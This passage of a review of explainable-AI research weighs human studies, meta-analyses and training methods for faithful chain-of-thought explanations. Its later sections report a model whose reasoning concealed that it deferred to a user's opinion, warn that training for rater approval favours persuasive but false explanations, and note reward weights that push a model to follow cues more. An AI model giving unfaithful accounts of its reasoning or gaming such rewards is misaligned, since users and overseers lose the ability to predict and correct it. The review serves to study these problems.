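The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI. This corrected four decisions but made four others wrong. People also became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The difference between r and w, which measures this ability, fell from 47.5 to 32.5 percentage points. A researcher who measured only trust would miss this decline and report a success.

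The same explanations would look useful with a better AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and r and w changed by the same amounts, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points. If it were right 60% of the time, accuracy would fall by 5 points. So an experiment with a very accurate AI can show a benefit from explanations that are merely persuasive.

### Do prediction tests forecast decisions?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same material for a prediction test and a decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of plates it had identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

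In the prediction test, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, worse than the 75% they would have scored by always expecting the AI to be right. Most people (62%) said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed photographs.

Another 102 people made the decision themselves. Those without help were right 46% of the time, those with the AI's advice 68%, and those with advice and explanations 74%. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists. When the AI was right, their accuracy was similar with photographs (78%) and lists (81%).

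The prediction scores did not reveal this difference. In the decision task, participants preferred the format that was worse for catching errors. They preferred the other format in the prediction test, but a single comparison can't show whether that would happen again. The study had only two kinds of explanation and no prediction group without explanations, so it shows that explanations with equal prediction scores can lead to different decisions, but not how closely simulatability gains and better decisions are related in general.

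The rise from 68% to 74% is less certain than it looks. The significance test appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw advice without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues do report repeating both experiments with an almost identical design and reaching the same main findings, which supports the result. Still, people who saw explanations did no better than the AI would have done alone.

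### Can a person and an AI together beat either alone?

If the AI alone would decide better, adding a person makes the decisions worse. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. Three of their examples are:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
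| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The last row is the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In each case, people's accuracy moved closer to the AI's but did not reach it. When an AI is this much more accurate than the person, almost anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their accuracy, so these studies could not show whether explanations helped people notice the AI's mistakes.

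Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The AI judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and got 42 of 50 right in each set (84%). It also answered 20 reasoning questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, and got 65% right. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the reasoning questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for the main study, with about 100 in each condition.

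Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words that supported that answer, while others saw highlights for both possible answers. For the reasoning questions, the explanations were short written arguments. The researchers also selected some highlights by hand to test whether explanations better than LIME's would help.

People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did better than both unaided people and the AI alone in all three tasks. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding highlights for the AI's answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the answer and confidence alone in any task.

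This negative result is much firmer than those of the small prediction studies. People's scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, so with 100 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 1.5 points. A gain of more than about a point is unlikely, at least for these reviews.

For beer reviews and reasoning questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books. Because they learned the correct answer after every review, they may have come to rely on the AI less.

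The researchers also tried to discourage overreliance with an adaptive explanation, which supported only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because most of the low-confidence answers were still right. In each set of reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who distrusted all 25 answers would have rejected 18 right answers along with the seven wrong ones. The confidence score already identified these 25 reviews, but to benefit from it, people had to work out which seven answers were wrong.

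### Pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine articles. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is one percentage point of accuracy.

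Compared with AI advice alone, advice with explanations had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), based on 11 comparisons with 999 observations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 0.7 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3. Compared with no help, advice with explanations had an effect of 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), based on 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants. The abstract describes this result as a positive impact of explainable AI, but the advice itself could account for nearly all of it.

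The effect also varies a lot between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of adding explanations in another study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The most negative result came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020). Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this ability. The best predictor of a correct decision was whether the AI had been right.

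The estimate of 0.07 is harder to interpret because the meta-analysis groups confidence scores with explanations, so the estimate partly reflects the effect of showing people how sure the AI was. The meta-analysis also leaves out the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, who showed confidence scores to everyone who had AI help and so had no group that received only the AI's advice.

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers three times as many articles. Using data from 7,706 participants, it found that adding explanations to advice improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. Feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and examples did not differ significantly in their effect. Both meta-analyses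 cover only classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, so they provide little evidence about how explanations affect longer work with a chatbot.

### Can people check the answer, and is it worth the effort?

Explanations may still help in particular circumstances, even though their average effect is near zero. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that they help when they let a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that she must give two months' notice and highlights the clause in her contract that requires it. She can read the clause and confirm the answer in seconds, whether or not she trusts the AI. A chart of how strongly each word influenced the AI would not let her verify the answer.

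Most of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested did not make answers easier to verify. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could save little time. A few positive phrases also can't show whether a whole review is positive. In one case the AI wrongly called a book review positive and highlighted its most favourable sentence, so a reader who stopped there would have missed the negative ending. For the reasoning questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every option, right or wrong, so a plausible argument was no evidence that the option was correct.

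The photographs of food fit the account better. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a reader could see the mismatch by comparing the pictures. The lists could also expose mistakes. One list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, which anyone comparing it with the photograph would have noticed. People still caught fewer errors with lists, so being able to check an explanation was not enough.

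Another account is that checking the AI's advice takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid mental effort unless they have a reason to make it. In a prediction test, participants have to study the explanation because the task is about the AI. When they make their own decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. Participants in the prediction test rated the lists as slightly more demanding than the photographs (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and the researchers suspect that people in the decision task accepted the AI's advice to avoid working through the lists.

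Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations, but two other observations support this account. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction test. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The paper also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best final decisions when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. Similarly, the formula in the apartment experiments did no significant harm when people priced every apartment first. These results suggest that the order of the steps matters, but they don't show that a better explanation would have had the same effect.

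Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% of the reviews right, which nobody could achieve by copying the AI, but explanations still added nothing. This suggests that effort isn't the only obstacle. However, everyone was offered the same bonus, so the study can't show whether a larger or smaller reward would change how people used the explanations. A direct test would vary both the reward and the difficulty of checking.

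The two accounts are compatible. To help, an explanation has to contain something a person can check, and checking it has to take less effort than the alternatives or be important enough to justify the time. Highlights on a short review give a person nothing to check, while a long but correct proof might take most readers too long to check.

### Explaining answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants would struggle to solve. They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

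There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
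| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.1% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% |

The abstract describes reasoning text and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", stating that they made people accept more answers whether right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell the two apart. The results don't support this description of reasoning text, which made people accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. Measured by the difference between these two acceptance rates, reasoning text helped as much as the two-sided arguments. The description fits the one-sided argument somewhat better, since people who read it accepted more wrong answers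 as well as more right ones.

The study's measure of false trust raises the same problem. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

Palod and colleagues report in their introduction that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust. But in their results, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with reasoning text, 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. They attribute the high figure without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population.

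All of these differences are uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with no explanation than with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.97). Compared directly, the two conditions differed by 7.3 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). In the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with two-sided ones (1.11 to 2.70). The direct difference was 11.1 percentage points, a small effect (Cohen's h = 0.22), and its interval also includes zero. The researchers made 15 comparisons with their model, so one or two results just below the 5% threshold are weak evidence.

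Two-sided arguments may still be a good choice when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful, since people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. Why they would work is less clear. In one example, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the solution. A reader could not use this to verify the answer, although it might encourage a closer look.

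Explanations may matter less when people can check an answer themselves. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. When they said they could not solve the problem, they judged it correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and between 51% and 59% of the time with one. The groups were small even before the results were split by level of knowledge, so these figures can only suggest a pattern.

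Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and reasoning text only 56.5%. When they found reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

### Tests with professionals

Most of these participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, and experts might get more from an explanation. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of professional fraud analysts, run with the financial company Feedzai. The analysts decided whether to approve or decline real past online purchases, so the researchers knew which had been fraudulent. The analysts always saw the purchase details and the model's score, and sometimes an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter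 (a method for models built from decision trees).

None of the three improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone. This result comes from the most realistic level of evaluation, but Chen and Talwalkar give no sample sizes or margins of error, so a small benefit remains possible. Their simulated evaluations on the fraud task, which used agents trained on correct answers, also found no benefit. This suggests that the main problem was probably not how the analysts read the explanations. The explanations may have added little information about fraud to the score and the purchase details.

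Their other project concerned the people who assign papers to reviewers at scientific conferences. The researchers gave stand-ins for these people a simplified task, which was to find the article that best matched a short summary. Highlights from existing explanation methods made participants more confident, and most believed the highlights had helped, but these participants made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores. In one example, only one candidate article mentioned rising river levels, as the summary did, but SHAP's highlights did not make that passage stand out.

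The researchers then built a tool that highlighted passages resembling the summary, rather than explaining the model's score. People who used it made better decisions than those who saw the scores alone. The researchers tested their own tool on a simplified task, so it still needs a trial with real conference organisers. But the result fits the verification account, because the highlights led people to the passages they needed to compare.

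## Can explanations be made to fit how people reason?

Researchers have tried to improve explanations by training models to explain themselves differently, choosing explanations to suit the reader, and letting readers explore or ask questions. All three approaches can help, but the largest gains so far are in how well language models predict the behavior of other language models. People have gained less, and some studies didn't measure how well people understood the model.

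### Training a model to explain itself predictably

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the simulation test into a training method. A language model earns a reward when its reasoning text lets a simulator predict its answer to a changed question. The method has five steps, and each new round of training repeats the last four:

1. The researchers pair each question with a changed version. In one setting, the original contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed version leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question. The researchers keep only related questions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's, so the simulator can't succeed by ignoring the explanation and answering for itself.
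2. The model answers both questions.
3. The simulator sees the original question, the reasoning text and the answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning text, as a baseline.
4. If the reasoning text led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to find a version that leads to the right one. For cues, the new text states openly that the cue influenced the answer.
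5. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −R · ln p(successful text) − 0.4 · R · ln(1 − p(unsuccessful text))

where p is the probability that the model would write that text and answer. The weight R is 5 for texts that changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

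In one test question, a woman had eaten the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and the cue was that the user did not think this was wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user. Its reasoning text mentioned the user's opinion but gave no sign that the opinion affected the answer. After training, the model gave the same answer, but its text stated that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its answer to the user's view. A reader could now predict that the model would answer differently without the cue. The model still deferred to the user, which the method doesn't try to prevent.

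To score the cue experiments, Hase and Potts used

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected · share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

so a simulator that suspected an influence every time would score zero. Across four datasets, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by 31 to 48 points. The abstract gives a gain of 35 "accuracy points", but this is also a G-mean. On one dataset, the share of influences detected reportedly rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a gain of at least 57 points, outside the range given for the four datasets, so they may come from a different run or a different way of averaging.

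The table shows some of the other results, including two kinds of test on material that the model had not seen in training.

| Explained model | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Cues favouring an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | New cues | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | New cues | 35% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions, after training on general ones | 25% | 72% |
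| Qwen3-235B | Cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

Prompting worked less well than training. The best prompt, which described how the test worked, raised Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, compared with about 36 for training. Increasing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort made little difference. Rewarding good explanations without rewriting bad ones took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it made the reasoning text about a third longer. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

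The method had much less effect on related questions without cues, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the reasoning text became more useful: its contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. On the other two, the model's answers just became easier to predict even without that text. On a fifth dataset, of general knowledge questions, there was no improvement.

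Another experiment suggests a reason. When the researchers put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, the model had no information about which cue to discuss, and a remark about the wrong one didn't help the simulator. Self-explanations have the same problem in ordinary use, because the model has no information about what its reader will want to predict next.

### Choosing examples with a model of the reader

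Bayesian teaching explains an AI without changing it, by selecting examples according to what a computer model predicts the reader would conclude from them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used it in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* to counter people's tendency to expect the AI to give the same answer they would.

Suppose an AI has labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the reader has to guess which of the two labels it chose. The method draws many sets of four training images, two of barns and two of flagpoles. It trains the reader model on each set and finds out how that model would label the photograph. If x is the photograph, y the AI's label and D a set of examples, the probability of choosing D is

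P(D | x, y) = f(y | x, D) / Σ f(y | x, D′)

where f is the probability that the reader model gives to the AI's label after learning from the examples, and the sum runs over all the sets drawn. A set that brings this probability to 0.9 is three times as likely to be chosen as one that brings it to 0.3. Applied to pixels, the same idea produces a saliency map, which is bright wherever showing a pixel tends to lead the reader model to the AI's label.

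In one experiment, 631 people predicted the labels that the classifier ResNet-50 had given to photographs. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw chosen examples and saliency maps.

| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The normalised gain is about 0.10. Even this depends on the choice of images, because the AI was wrong on two thirds of them. At these rates, the explanations would worsen people's predictions for any AI that was right more than about 64% of the time.

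The reader model also contributed less than the overall gain suggests. The improvement on the AI's mistakes came from the saliency maps, which are mathematically equivalent to those of RISE, an existing feature attribution method. Chosen examples were better than random ones when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. They therefore supported expectations that were already correct but did little to change wrong ones, even though changing those was the method's purpose.

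Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried the approach with seven radiology residents and a medical student. The AI looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Participants saw four examples with saliency maps and then predicted the AI's diagnosis of a new X-ray. On average, they correctly predicted six of the AI's eight diagnoses, although half of those diagnoses were wrong.

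This result is weak evidence that the examples helped, because the study had no comparison group without explanations. Participants also saw a saliency map of the new X-ray before they made their prediction. The map showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each point, and the AI calculated its diagnosis from those same probabilities. A bright map could therefore have given away the answer, a problem called label leakage.

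### Answering "why this and not that?"

A contrastive explanation also adapts to the reader by comparing what happened with what the reader expected. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that this can make the explainer's job easier, since only the differences between the two cases matter.

The difficulty is finding out which alternative the reader has in mind. Miller points out that an explainer can sometimes ask, but may otherwise have to infer it. Language models might be able to infer it from the wording of a question, but *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) found no earlier work on how well their guesses match people's.

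In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. A simulated AI recommended one exercise, and a separate model, trained on other laypeople's answers, predicted which alternative a participant was likely to choose. GPT-4 then explained how the two exercises differed. For someone who wanted to lose weight, it might write that running is better than pilates because running is a cardio exercise.

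The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. On the last five, people who had seen these contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% after no AI help. The eight-point advantage over ordinary explanations was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of five.

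When the explanation used a random alternative, people were right 41% of the time. The difference from their accuracy with the predicted alternative was only marginally significant, so it isn't clear how much anticipating the reader's answer mattered. The study also measured how much people learned about choosing exercises, but nobody had to predict the AI, so the study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations improve simulatability.

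Counterfactual explanations state what change to the input would have led to a different output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave an interval. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model relative to a control group. This doesn't establish that intervals are better than single values, because two formats can have similar effects even when only one reaches statistical significance.

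### Letting readers explore and ask questions

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Bayesian teaching as assuming a passive reader, though researchers could extend it to readers who ask questions. Interactive explanations let readers look for the information they lack, so nobody has to predict what that is.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether control over explanations helps people understand a model. They gave 64 students 30 minutes to study a classifier with five inputs, labelled A to E so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. All the students could request as many sets of counterfactual examples as they liked. One group could also move sliders to make changes to an input more or less likely, or rule them out. The computer set the sliders at random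 for a second group, and they stayed fixed for the third.

Neither understanding nor satisfaction differed significantly between groups. Students who controlled the sliders scored 7.4 out of 10 on questions about the model, compared with 7.7 for those with fixed settings. The students with control explored about twice as much, but they were more frustrated and rated their own understanding lower. With just over 20 people per group, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about one point either way, so control could still modestly help or harm understanding.

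Of the ten points, three were for predicting the model's output and two were for identifying which change would reverse it. The published averages for the questions about changes are above the maximum of 2, so the paper has probably swapped the rows for these two measures. If so, students in every group predicted about four in five outputs correctly.

Earlier results were mixed. Kölmel and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved both measured and self-reported understanding, and a 2022 study by Bove and colleagues in which they improved only satisfaction. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that some of the reported benefits came from extra information, because interactive versions often let people see more of the model than static ones did. Their own study controlled for this, but it tested sliders, and using a slider is quite different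 from asking questions in a conversation.

*Explanation Navigator* tested conversation. In interviews, nine people without training in machine learning studied three explanations of a credit decision, including curves that showed how the prediction would change as one input varied. All nine took the shape of the curves as a sign of how important each input had been to the current prediction, which the curves don't show. Seeing the other explanations alongside the curves often reinforced such mistakes. One participant noticed that a feature attribution agreed with his reading of the curves and concluded that he had read them correctly.

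An ordinary chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not reliably correct these misreadings either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first conclusion. The researchers built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation can't answer the question, then provides an explanation that can. This design follows research on teaching, which found that correcting a misconception works better when the lesson identifies the mistake and also gives the right answer.

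In an online study with 316 people, the new chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support. This does test understanding, but of the explanation rather than the model, so someone could learn that a curve doesn't show importance and still be unable to predict the next credit decision. The study still addresses the overgeneralisation that people showed even with completely accurate explanations.

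### The risk of optimising for approval

A developer could instead train a model to give explanations that people rate highly. But raters see one answer and its explanation, and usually don't see what the model would do in other cases. A false explanation therefore gets the same reward as a true one if they sound equally sensible, and training favours the false one if it sounds better.

The doughnut question shows how this could happen. Before training, the model's explanation was that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. Afterwards, its explanation was that it was changing its answer to please the user. Many raters would probably prefer the first explanation, although the second is much more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Sun warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Ratings are unlikely to reveal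 the problem, since Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how convincing an explanation was and how well it predicted what the model did.

Supporters of simulation training can reply that it is harder for a model to score well through persuasion alone when explanations are judged by prediction. The simulator's score depends on what the model actually answers, so a convincing but false explanation leads to a wrong prediction and counts against the model. This is a strong reason to prefer prediction to ratings as a training signal. Hase and Potts also penalise misleading texts more heavily than merely unhelpful ones.

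But the reply holds only for the kinds of question that the training covers. Training on cues did not improve predictions on related questions, nor did training on related questions improve predictions on cues. Even direct training on cues against an answer barely helped with new questions of that kind. A model could therefore explain accurately how a professor's opinion affects its answers and still give a misleading account of how it treats job applicants.

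A model can also earn the reward by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. Hase and Potts found that setting the weight R above 5 could make the model follow cues more often, because it gets a large reward for acknowledging a cue's influence only when the cue did influence it. The model would then explain itself accurately but behave worse.

The remaining problem is that the simulator is not a person. When there are only two possible answers, an explanation only has to convey whether the model's answer will change, and it could do so with a phrase that the simulator responds to but that means nothing to people. Having an untrained copy of the model rewrite the explanation probably limits this, and a plain statement that the user's opinion changed the answer should help people as well as the simulator. The small gains on ordinary questions are harder to interpret, because they could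 come from wording that suits a particular simulator. Bayesian teaching has a similar weakness, since its model of the reader predicted which examples would help people when the AI was right but not when the AI was wrong.

A better test would train a model against one simulator and then have people predict the model's answers to new kinds of questions, using explanations it wrote before and after training. If people's predictions improved about as much as the simulator's, the training would have made the explanations more informative in a way that people can use. If only the simulator's predictions improved, developers would have a better automatic monitor but no reason to expect users to understand the model any better.
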